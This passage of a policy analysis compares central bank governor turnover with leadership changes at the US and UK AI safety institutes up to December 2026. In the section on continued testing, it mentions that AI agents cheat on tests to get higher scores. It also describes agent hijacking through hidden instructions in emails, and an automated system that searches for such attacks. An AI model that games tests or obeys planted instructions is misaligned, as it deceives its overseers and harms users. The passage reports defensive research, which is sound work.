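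In 2011, Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu separated early removals of central bank governors, and replacements by allies of the government, from routine changes at the end of a term. As Bolhuis and colleagues summarise it, only the political changes raised inflation. Counting departures is therefore less informative than knowing why each governor left and who came next.

### Political changes of governor since 2000

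To collect that information, Bolhuis and colleagues searched news reports on each of their 132 changes of governor, mainly in the trade publication Central Banking. They classed a change as routine if it followed the normal rules and no report mentioned friction with the government or political favour towards the successor. All three economists then read the coverage of the remaining cases, set aside departures caused by a personal scandal, and classed the rest as politically motivated.

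By this method, 38 per cent of the changes were political. The share was 13 per cent in advanced economies (5 of 39) and 48 per cent in emerging markets (45 of 93). Eleven of the 28 economies had no political changes, while in four emerging markets at least three-quarters of the changes were political.

Much of this would not have shown up in the turnover rate. There were 132 leadership changes in 28 economies over 25 years, or about 0.19 per economy per year, just below the level that worried Cukierman and colleagues.

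| | Politically motivated | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 50 | 82 |
| Average tenure of the departing governor | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Successor promoted from within the central bank | 30% | 52% |
| Successor had mainly worked in central banking | 32% | 56% |
| Successor had a PhD | 34% | 60% |
| Successor belonged to a political party on taking office | 15 of 50 | 4 of 82 |
| Successor held unorthodox views | 36% | 12% |

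The rows on successors are relevant to staff continuity. After a routine change, most new governors already worked at the bank and presumably knew its staff and habits. After a political change, seven in ten came from outside. A government that wants a different policy has reason not to promote a deputy who helped make the old one.

The 38 per cent is not the share of governors whose legal terms governments broke. In 2016 Raghuram Rajan left the Reserve Bank of India at the end of a three-year term. For two decades every governor had received a two-year extension, but Rajan had come under public attack and did not get one. In Argentina in 2015, incoming president Mauricio Macri said that the governor, Alejandro Vanoli, wasn't qualified, and named a replacement. Vanoli resigned, which Bolhuis and colleagues cite as a clear case of resignation under pressure. A rule against dismissal would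 not have helped Rajan, whose term had ended, and it could have helped Vanoli only if he had been willing to stay and contest his removal.

This partly explains why countries with stronger legal independence had about as large a share of political changes as countries with weaker laws, which is the most discouraging finding for supporters of fixed terms. The legal score also did not predict the gap between expected long-term inflation and the official target. Forecasters expected inflation to exceed the target by about one percentage point where most changes were political, and by more than two where nearly all were.

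Still, the result doesn't show that removal rules are worthless. The legal score covers many things besides dismissal, such as the bank's goals and how much it may lend to the government. The count of political changes includes cases where a government appointed a loyalist after a normal retirement, which no removal rule could have prevented. Governments may also respond to a strong law by taking more care to appoint an ally at the start, because they can't sack a governor later. Bolhuis and colleagues cite work by Vasso Ioannidou and others which found that political appointments became more common after reforms that gave central banks more freedom.

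### Why the successor matters

Bolhuis and colleagues tracked the economy for two years after each announcement of a new governor. They compared it with economies that had no change of governor around that time, and allowed for recent inflation, growth, interest rates and exchange rates. They left out countries at war, countries with pegged currencies and periods of short-term lending from the International Monetary Fund. Interest rates began to fall about six months after a political change, and inflation began to rise after about nine. Forecasters did not expect the government to borrow more, so higher government spending probably doesn't explain the boom. The margins of error are wide, and the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

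The economists needed a different method for long-term expectations because forecasters report them only a few times a year. They compared each country with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier path had been similar. Two years after a political change, expected inflation five years ahead was only 0.2 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. That small average obscures the difference between unorthodox and orthodox governors described earlier.

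In this study, an orthodox governor sticks to ordinary tools such as the short-term interest rate, follows predictable rules and refuses to finance the government. An unorthodox one is more willing to experiment or to help with the government's finances. The table shows, in percentage points, how forecasters reacted to each kind.

| | Routine appointment | Political, orthodox | Political, unorthodox |
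|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the expected interest rate when expected inflation rises by one point | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Rise in expected inflation one year ahead after a one-point inflation surprise | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| The same, three years ahead | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Forecasters expected any political appointee to be somewhat softer on inflation, but they took a month of high inflation as a sign of more to come only if the appointee was unorthodox. In 32 of the 50 political changes the new governor was orthodox, so most of these governments got a person they preferred without doing lasting damage to the bank's credibility.

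The same could be true of an AI safety institute. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model probably cares less about why the last director left than about whether the new director can keep it confidential and test it honestly.

Bolhuis and colleagues used news from the time of a change to judge whether it was political, but they used coverage of the governor's whole term to judge whether the governor was orthodox. A governor who let inflation run for four years would probably be labelled unorthodox for that reason. The difference in outcomes between orthodox and unorthodox governors may therefore partly result from how they were labelled.

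The scandal rule is also open to doubt. The economists classed two exits as scandals without a political motive: Philipp Hildebrand's in Switzerland in 2012, after his wife's currency purchase, and Hafize Gaye Erkan's in Turkey in 2024, after press reports about her father. In both cases the deputy took over, which supports that reading. But a government can also look for a scandal to use against a governor, and newspapers may never report quiet pressure. Only five changes in advanced economies were classed as political, so judging one or two cases differently would noticeably change the 13 per cent figure.

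### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The most closely watched test of a protected term came in the United States. President Trump spent much of 2025 demanding that Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, lower interest rates, and talking about dismissing him. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating his testimony to Congress about a building renovation, and called the investigation a pretext for pressure over rates. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said he would oppose any nominee to the Fed's board until the matter was settled.

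Powell served out his term as chair. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, replaced him in the spring and faced his first rate decision in June with inflation high (Scripps News, *Warsh faces first big test as Fed chair with markets watching closely*, 2026). A chair also holds a separate, longer term as a governor. Most leave the board when they stop being chair, but Powell stayed, which denied the President a vacancy to fill. Williams (2026) warned in *Who really controls the Fed board?* that this could lead to a power struggle unlike any there in a generation.

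Lisa Cook's case tested the removal rule. No president had tried to fire a Federal Reserve governor in the Fed's 111 years. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance regulator, posted a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021, the year before she joined the board. Within half an hour Trump called on her to resign. Five days later he announced that he had dismissed her, though her term ran until 2038. Cook denied the allegations and called them a pretext for removing her over monetary policy, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

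Cook kept her seat because a district judge ordered in September that she could stay while the case went on. The government argued that courts had no power to do this and could at most award back pay afterwards. If the U.S. Supreme Court had agreed, the protection would have been nearly worthless, since a president could remove a governor on any excuse and have a friendlier board for years before losing the case. The Court ruled for Cook, five to four, in June 2026.

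The majority described the central issue in terms similar to those of Bolhuis and colleagues. A court must ask whether the stated cause shows that the governor is unfit or whether the President simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise, a President could use any past misstep as an excuse for dismissal, and governors would know this when they voted.

But the Court ruled only that Trump had given Cook no proper notice or chance to reply. It didn't decide whether the mortgage allegations were true or serious enough to justify removing her, and it didn't accept the district judge's view that only conduct in office can count. In a footnote, the majority said that the President was free to try again. By October he was doing so, according to Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026), and the White House hearing that Cook declined to attend in November looks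 like an attempt to supply the missing procedure. If Trump dismisses her again, judges will have to decide the questions the Court left open in June.

The Senate may matter more than the courts for the next two years. Democrats won control of it in November 2026, and Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block nominees they consider too close to the administration. Nick Timiraos of the Wall Street Journal called this potentially the strongest check so far, in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026). He listed the earlier checks as Tillis's blockade, Powell's decision to stay and the court rulings.

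Only the last of those came from the removal rule, and all of them depended on particular people being willing to fight. Cook has spent more than fifteen months defending her seat. A protected term helps most when the person holding it badly wants to stay, and the director of an AI safety institute, who could get a much better-paid job at a company the following week, might well decide not to fight.

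### Whether Congress could protect the US institute's director

On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court also made this kind of protection much harder to create elsewhere. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lets the President dismiss the leaders of executive agencies at will. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Six justices reasoned that these are the President's own powers, so anyone who uses them must answer to him.

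The Court had signalled in 2025 that it would treat the Federal Reserve differently, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported. In Cook's case, the majority said the Federal Reserve differs because it sets its own budget, commercial banks own its regional banks, and representatives of those banks help set interest rates. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings and asked how history could support both a general rule and an exception to it, according to Talking Points Memo.

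The AI institute has none of these features. Congress couldn't easily extend the exception to the institute by moving it into the Federal Reserve, because the majority in Cook's case said it was not approving any new regulatory powers with only a distant connection to monetary policy. An institute that only ran tests might avoid that warning, but one that licensed auditors probably would not.

A more promising route relies on the director's modest rank. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lower-ranking officials, known as inferior officers, and H.R. 9363 would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the institute's director this way. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of certain inferior officers, in decisions almost a century apart, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal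 Protections* (2026). *Slaughter* did not overrule those decisions, though its reasoning puts them in doubt.

In 2010 the Court struck down an arrangement in which protected officials could be removed only by other protected officials. The institute wouldn't have that problem, because the President can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time. The greater difficulty is that the Court has described the exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and "no policymaking or administrative authority". A director who hires staff, signs agreements with companies and chooses which dangers to test for has both kinds of authority. Congress might have a better chance of protecting a narrower post, such as a chief tester who only certifies and releases results.

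Another argument is that the institute doesn't use the President's powers. The majority in *Slaughter* left room for bodies whose work is only "investigative and informative", and said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. That describes the institute's work well. But the institute sits inside an executive department and takes on tasks from the White House, which makes it hard to present as an arm of Congress.

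Congress could create its own testing body. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term, and the President can't dismiss them. An AI testing office on this model would have much stronger legal protection. But it would lose NIST's laboratories and perhaps some of the security agencies' trust. Companies might also hesitate to hand unreleased models to an office that works for 535 members of Congress.

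Congress could also set a term without protection from removal, but this would achieve little in law. The majority in Cook's case explained that such a term sets a date by which the official must leave but doesn't stop the President from dismissing them sooner. FBI directors have a ten-year term of this kind, and Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. An unprotected term does at least make an early exit conspicuous. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission have no written protection from removal, yet presidents had generally treated them as independent. Such a custom can last for decades, but an official can't enforce it in court once a president ignores it.

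Adopting a removal rule that the Court later found unconstitutional would carry little risk for the institute itself, because the Court usually strikes out only that rule and leaves the rest of the law in place. But Gorsuch warned that legislators who give an agency wide powers because its leaders are independent may later find that the President controls those powers. H.R. 9363 gives the director few powers over companies, so this matters less now than it would if Congress gave the institute a licensing role.

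### Protecting the practice instead of the person

Congress could also set rules for how agencies work, regardless of who can dismiss their leaders. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general agency procedures. It suggests, for example, that Congress could require a quorum or votes from both parties before an agency's board can act.

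For the AI institute, a law could say that the director "shall" publish the results of each test within 90 days of a model's release, with exceptions for classified material and dangerous detail. The President could still dismiss the director, but the next director would have the same duty. This would protect the commitment to publish more directly than a fixed term would. It would do less to keep the findings independent, since a compliant director could meet the deadline with a bland report. The exceptions would also need an outside check, perhaps by a congressional committee with security clearance, because an unwilling administration could otherwise classify everything.

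H.R. 9363, as drafted, protects neither the person nor the practice.

### A statutory body in Britain

Britain has no equivalent obstacle, because its courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for giving an official too much protection from dismissal. If a government were willing to propose it, Parliament could make the UK institute a statutory body and give its head a fixed term, like the one the Bank of England's governor already has.

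The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the economy and the public finances, would be a better model than the Bank. Like an AI safety institute, it has no power to set policy and can only publish findings, which ministers may dislike. Under a 2011 Act, the Chancellor appoints its chair for five years, but needs the House of Commons Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss them. The Act also requires the OBR to publish forecasts at least twice a year and to work objectively and impartially.

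In September 2022 Liz Truss's new government got round it without dismissing the chair or cutting short his term. The Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast to go with them. The price of government debt fell sharply, partly because investors noticed that the forecast was missing. In 2024 Parliament responded with an Act that lets the OBR assess major tax and spending plans even if the Chancellor hasn't asked.

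The same danger would be worse for an AI safety institute. Investors expect a budget forecast on a known date, and they can punish a government within hours if it doesn't appear. If a minister launched a public service built on a new AI model without asking the institute to test it, very few people would know that a test was missing. An Act for the UK institute would therefore need to make the duty to test and publish as firm as the director's term.

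A legal term of office in Britain would last only as long as Parliament wanted it to. A government with a majority can repeal any Act, but it has to do so in public, with debates and votes, and the delay gives opponents time to organise.

### What would settle the question

The United States lacks a court ruling on an inferior officer who was appointed by a department head and is protected from dismissal by statute. The full appeals court that agreed in June 2026 to consider dismissals under Article II may partly settle the question. If its judges accept that the President can override the job protection of ordinary career officials, a protected term for the institute's director would have almost no chance of surviving. If they reject that argument, Congress could reasonably try to create one. The final outcome of Cook's case also matters, because a ruling that an old mortgage form is sufficient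 cause for dismissal would weaken every protection with the same wording.

Even if a director won in court, that still wouldn't show that protected directors keep more promises. The best evidence would come from an institute that gained a protected term while its budget, staff and access to models stayed roughly the same. Researchers could list every model it had tested and compare the share that led to a public report before and after the change. Only years under a government that had not chosen the director and disliked the institute's findings would count.

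## What lasted at the US institute after its directors left

The US institute has never had a director with a protected term, and since February 2024 it has spent more time without a permanent director than with one. Its staff have still kept testing models. It kept publishing reports for sixteen months after its first director left, then stopped in June 2026, when it again had a permanent director.

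### Who led the institute

| Dates | Head | Status | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Left weeks after the change of government |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | NIST's documents from the period name nobody | Unclear | |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Chosen as director | The administration replaced him within days |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Director | Resigned |
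| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman | Acting head, while also running NIST | Still acting in November 2026 |

It is unclear who ran the institute in the fourteen months after Kelly left. In June 2025 a NIST slide on leadership changes listed seven people, none of them at the institute, although the next slide announced the institute's new name. A NIST organisation chart updated that September omits the institute. In March 2026 the institute's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the institute's work at a briefing for NIST's advisory committee, and the slides name no director.

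Whoever managed the daily work presumably answered to Craig Burkhardt, who was only acting director of NIST. NIST's last permanent director left in December 2024, according to its list of directors. Raman took office on 30 June 2026. For more than a year, then, neither the institute nor its parent body had a permanent head that NIST had named.

Accounts of Burns's brief appointment conflict. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An earlier version of that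 story had said Burns would leave the institute. On either account, Burns had no time to do anything at the institute that could have lost him the job.

Fall had a more conventional background for a federal science post. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. When he resigned, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but the department's April statement had called him the next director without mentioning a time limit. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but the post was still empty four months later.

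### Counting the changes of leader

The institute's turnover rate depends on which events count as a change of leader and which starting date is used. By early December 2026, 2.83 years had passed since Kelly's appointment and 3.08 years since the Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023.

| What counts as a change | Changes | Rate per year since February 2024 | Rate per year since November 2023 |
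|---|---|---|---|
| A director who clearly took office leaves (Kelly, Fall) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus Burns | 3 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Any change in who is in charge, including the start of the long vacancy | 4 | 1.41 | 1.30 |

All six rates are far above 0.25, the top of the range at which Cukierman and colleagues began to worry about central banks. But with so few events, chance could explain some of this. If directors left at random, once every four years on average, the chance of two or more departures in 2.83 years would be about 16 per cent, and of three or more about 3.5 per cent. Two departures could easily happen by chance but three would be unusual, so it matters a good deal whether Burns ever held the job.

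MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* accurately called Fall's exit the second leadership change in three months. Annualizing that figure gives eight changes a year, an absurd rate that results from measuring over such a short period.

Vacancies also lower the rate, because nobody can leave an empty post, and this flaw matters more here than at a central bank. If the long vacancy had lasted until today, the institute would have had only one departure, and a rate of 0.35. The share of time with a permanent director is more informative. Kelly served about twelve months and Fall about three, so the institute had a permanent director for about 15 of 34 months, or 44 per cent.

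### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 from its semiconductor offices and 31 from the rest of the agency. Axios reported at the time that the cuts did not include any technical staff at the institute. In February, weeks after the new administration took office, NIST staff had expected about 497 dismissals, and press reports had described the institute as gutted.

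The government did not remove most of the institute's testers, though it could have, since almost all of them were probably probationary employees. People still often cite the episode as evidence that the Trump administration, in its first weeks, destroyed the institute's ability to test models.

A threat of dismissal can still drive people out. Testers who spent February expecting to lose their jobs had good reason to look for others, and a resignation in April would not appear in the March figures. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute "has experienced departures", but gave no numbers, names or reasons. NIST hasn't published them either. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a staff turnover rate, which would be more useful than the rate for directors.

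### Paul Christiano's move away from testing

Paul Christiano, the institute's best-known technical employee, outlasted Kelly and Burns, and probably Fall. The Biden administration hired him as head of AI safety. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, he was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. Transformer still described him as head of AI safety in July 2026.

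By September Christiano had a different role. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board and the committee that oversees safety across the company. He would also be a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The announcement describes him as a senior tech advisor at the institute. According to a note at the end, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

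It is uncertain whether Paul Christiano still advises the institute. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes his advisory role in the past tense. In November, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center, the research nonprofit he founded, and as former head of AI safety at the institute. None of these sources gives a leaving date. Either way, by September he was no longer doing the work the government had hired him to do.

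Christiano's recusal also shows how much a small team can lose through a conflict of interest. He might favour OpenAI, and a board member of one company could also gain from harsh findings about its rivals. He therefore has to stay away from every company's models, and the institute loses all of his testing.

He stayed for more than a year and a half under an administration whose Commerce Secretary had attacked the old institute's approach. That is a long time compared with the tenures of the institute's directors, and supporters of career staff hope for this kind of loyalty. He still left for a better-connected job at a company whose models the institute tests, as supporters of short tours would have expected.

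### Testing continued

The March 2026 briefing is the fullest public account of what the institute was testing after more than a year without a named director. Staff ran automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. They also tested models for dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, and tested how easily an attacker could take control of AI agents. When new Chinese models came out, staff produced quick assessments of them.

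Agreements with three leading AI companies, which the briefing doesn't name, gave the institute access to models before and after release. The companies also waived their terms of service so that testers could try to break the models' safeguards. The institute chaired a task force on national security testing whose members included the National Security Agency and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security.

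Research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, survived the change of government. The institute published early experiments in January 2025. Staff had built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. By March 2026 the institute also had a system that searches for new attacks by trying many, keeping the ones that work best, varying them and trying again. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model. Security tests that use only known attacks often make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker who can adapt will find something the tests left out.

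NIST used this system to show that Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones. The comparison suited the Trump administration, but it relied on methods that staff had begun to develop under Biden.

Transformer's two sources said in July 2026 that testing was continuing as it always had. But Transformer also found that when OpenAI and Anthropic released their newest models, their safety documents listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US one. The US institute may have found serious flaws that weren't listed, since companies choose whom to credit and the institute's agreements provide for sharing results confidentially, but the public can't tell.

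### What the institute stopped publishing

The institute's publications had begun to narrow in scope well before they stopped. In late 2024, under Kelly, the US and UK institutes published joint test reports on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both assessments of named models in the March 2026 briefing were about DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The President's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for evaluating Chinese models, including how far they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and publishing the evaluations "as appropriate".

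The institute was still publishing a good deal about methods, including draft guidelines on automated testing, papers on statistics and on monitoring models after release, and a description of how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores. A company could use this work to test its own models better, but readers could not learn from it whether a particular American model was dangerous.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended, so the institute presumably kept its access to the companies' models. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press reported more broadly in November that the institute had stopped publishing its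 research, which would include the papers on methods.

Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. In November, the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the institute and received a general statement about American leadership in AI.

Reports came out during the fourteen-month vacancy, and the order to stop them came while Fall was in charge. This suggests that having a director in post is not enough to protect publication. But Fall had no protected term and may have had no authority to refuse, so the episode doesn't show what a protected director would have done.

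### Who gives the institute its orders

Three senior officials from the institute were to move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information on 12 October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press described looser, informal reporting, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the institute.

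The White House apparently became involved earlier. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months before, which would be around April. If so, the White House was already helping to run the institute when publication stopped, and Fall may never have been fully in charge.

The administration said it made the October move to improve coordination. According to a White House official, problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to the President's staff who make decisions about AI. The events of the previous summer support this argument.

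In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The institute seems to have tested the model days beforehand, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on which advisers, cabinet members and business leaders could sway the President, and that the institute's tests seem to have had little influence. The institute had a similarly small role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A testing body whose leaders have close access to the decision-makers might at least get its results read in time.

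The institute did not break any of the five commitments by being ignored, because it had promised to produce findings, not to decide policy. Moving its leaders into the White House does put at risk its commitment to reach findings free of political direction. The same official would request the test, hear the result and defend the President's decision about it, so testers could know which result that official wanted without an explicit order.

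The need for coordination doesn't explain the silence either. Officials could consult the institute before every decision and still let it publish a report afterwards. A short delay might be reasonable while the government works out what to do about a dangerous model, but this delay has lasted five months, and the public has been using the models for most of that time.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders have had no new reports to check since June. In the clearest example of political instruction on content, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's general guidance on AI risks. That guidance contains advice, not test results, but the instruction shows that the administration is willing to tell NIST what to leave out.

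The institute's new superiors may not last any longer than its directors. According to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the administration replaced Cairncross on 19 November. He was one of the two officials to whom the institute reportedly answered. In October the President had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. The institute's staff could now plausibly take instructions from Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, the new cyber director or Clayton. A fixed term for the institute's director would resolve only a small part of this uncertainty.

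H.R. 9363 would order a study of whether the institute should leave NIST, and some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the departments of energy, defence or state, Transformer reports.

### Foreign partners, risks and two new names

The institute's cooperation with Britain continues, at least formally. The March 2026 briefing lists an agreement with the UK institute, and Transformer confirmed in July that the two bodies had a memorandum on sharing research and testing. It is harder to judge how much they actually share. The US institute has stopped publishing, so a joint report like those of 2024 could appear only if the UK institute published it alone.

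The purpose of international work has also changed. In March, the institute's five focus areas included shaping the international environment in favour of American AI and tracking competition with China. British and American testers can easily work together on a hacking test under those goals, but other countries might wonder whether the institute is a scientific partner or a promoter of American AI.

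The institute kept working on a wider range of risks than its official language suggests. Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the security of AI agents were all on the list in March 2026, and all had teams in September. Two of the five focus areas concern the security of American AI, but none mentions safety or AI systems escaping human control, the danger that had most worried many of the people who campaigned for such institutes. But staff did study how agents cheat on tests, a related problem because a model that cheats on a test may also deceive the people supervising it.

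When Lutnick announced the institute's first new name in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie said that the core mission was continuing under a new name with support from both parties. MacKenzie was right about testing for at least the next year and a half, but Lutnick's words were a better guide to the purpose of the tests.

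By October 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, but the Associated Press reports that President Trump uses it for AI in general. The new name therefore doesn't require the institute to study anything new. Reuters described its work under that name as evaluating advanced models for safety and capabilities, which would also have described its work in 2024.

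### Why testing survived

One explanation is that the staff provided the continuity. The testers kept their methods and their contacts at the companies through the long vacancy and several changes of leader. They could not keep control of the results, because publishing a report requires approval from superiors and running a test mostly doesn't. This explanation fits the record on the five commitments quite well. Testing and the range of risks, which depend most on daily technical work, changed least, while publication and freedom from political direction, which depend on superiors, suffered most.

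Testing may instead have survived because the administration wanted it. In June 2025 Lutnick made the institute the companies' main contact for testing, and in July the AI Action Plan gave it evaluations to carry out. From then on, staff who tested models were following instructions, so their continued work is little evidence of whether they could have resisted a hostile government.

Only evidence from the period between Kelly's departure in February 2025 and Lutnick's announcement in June can distinguish the two. For about four months the institute had no named director and no public sign that the new government wanted its work. Little is known about which tests it ran then. The government also spared the institute's technical staff in March, which may mean somebody senior already wanted testing to continue.

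The administration's wishes don't explain everything either. It had asked for reports on Chinese models, and these didn't embarrass anyone in Washington, yet the June order seems to have stopped them along with the rest. If the administration's wishes had decided what was published, those reports would have continued. The order looks more like a general clampdown during a policy dispute than a considered decision about each kind of report.

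The two explanations can both be partly true. When the White House became alarmed about powerful models in the spring of 2026, it could get them tested within days because a trained team with access to companies already existed. If the testers had left in 2025, it would have had to hire new ones first. Staff continuity seems to have let testing start quickly once politicians wanted it. The evidence that it could have kept testing going against their wishes is much weaker.

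The most useful evidence would be a dated list of the tests from February to June 2025 that shows who asked for each one. If staff kept testing American models on their own initiative in those months, the case for staff continuity would be far stronger, but if testing paused until Lutnick's announcement, the administration deserves most of the credit. Congress could request the list without revealing any test results.

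Staff records would also help show whether long-serving staff preserved the quality of the institute's tests. If the tests are as good as before but only a quarter of the technical staff from January 2025 are still there, long service can't be the explanation, although good documentation or well-managed handovers might be. If three-quarters are still there, long service remains a plausible explanation, but the records alone couldn't rule out documentation or handovers.

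Unpublished reports could show whether staff have kept the habit of publishing. Staff who expect to publish again will probably keep writing up their tests in a form that outsiders could read. If the White House lifted the ban and a dozen finished reports appeared within a month, the staff would have kept that habit as well as the ability to run tests. A year without any reports would mean that people inside the institute, as well as outside it, had abandoned the commitment to publish.

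Now that Christiano has withdrawn from testing, the institute could run a smaller experiment. It could have its present team retest a model it tested in early 2026, using the original written instructions, and compare the scores. A much lower score would suggest that the institute lost some of its testing skill when he withdrew or when others left.

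## What lasted at the UK institute under three prime ministers

The UK institute has lost as many directors as the American one, but it has kept publishing. On 1 December 2026 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, a report on how two of OpenAI's newest models broke into a simulated company network. By then the institute had served under three prime ministers from two parties and changed its name, and the department that founded it no longer existed.

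### Three prime ministers and three directors

According to The Star, Rishi Sunak announced the institute in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that the pace of AI surprised even them.

| Period | Prime minister | Name and department | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | AI Safety Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Oliver Ilott |
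| July 2024 to February 2025 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | The same | Oliver Ilott |
| February to August 2025 | Keir Starmer | AI Security Institute, in DSIT | Oliver Ilott |
| About September 2025 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer | The same | Adam Beaumont (interim) |
| Since July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office | Adam Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete from August |

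Burnham broke up DSIT within days of taking office. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for the institute since autumn 2025, moved with it, according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, the think tank researcher Heloise Dunlop called the break-up a mistake because reorganisations take time and money and leave staff unsure of their jobs. For the institute, though, the move looks more like a promotion. On 30 November, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

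The UK institute has changed director twice in the 3.08 years since November 2023, a turnover rate of 0.65 a year. This matches the US rate over the same period, counting only Elizabeth Kelly and Chris Fall, and is more than three times the 0.19 for the central banks that Bolhuis and colleagues studied. But Beaumont was only an interim director, and the UK rate falls to 0.32 if his departure is excluded. The UK institute had a permanent director for about 25 of those 37 months, compared with about 15 in the United States.

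Neither Ilott nor Beaumont appears to have been sacked. The government promoted Ilott in August 2025, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ when de Zoete arrived. Bolhuis and colleagues would probably have called both changes routine. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) interpreted Beaumont's arrival as a further step towards security and defence, so ministers may have wanted a different emphasis. But they had already renamed the institute while Ilott was director. They also advertised for a permanent director in June 2026, before Burnham took office, so he did not create the vacancy.

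### People who stayed by changing jobs

| Person | Early role | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Still listed as chair in the middle of the year |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Director general for AI, still recruiting for the institute in June |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Announced that he was leaving |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer from 2023 | Left that post at the end of September and became vice-chair |
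| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute | Chief strategy officer |
| Henry de Zoete | Government adviser who helped to set up the institute | Director since August |

Hogarth is the only one of the six who has kept the same job throughout. The institute's first director, chief scientist and technology chief all left their posts, or announced that they would, between August 2025 and September 2026. But most of the people in the table stayed close enough to the institute to answer a successor's questions.

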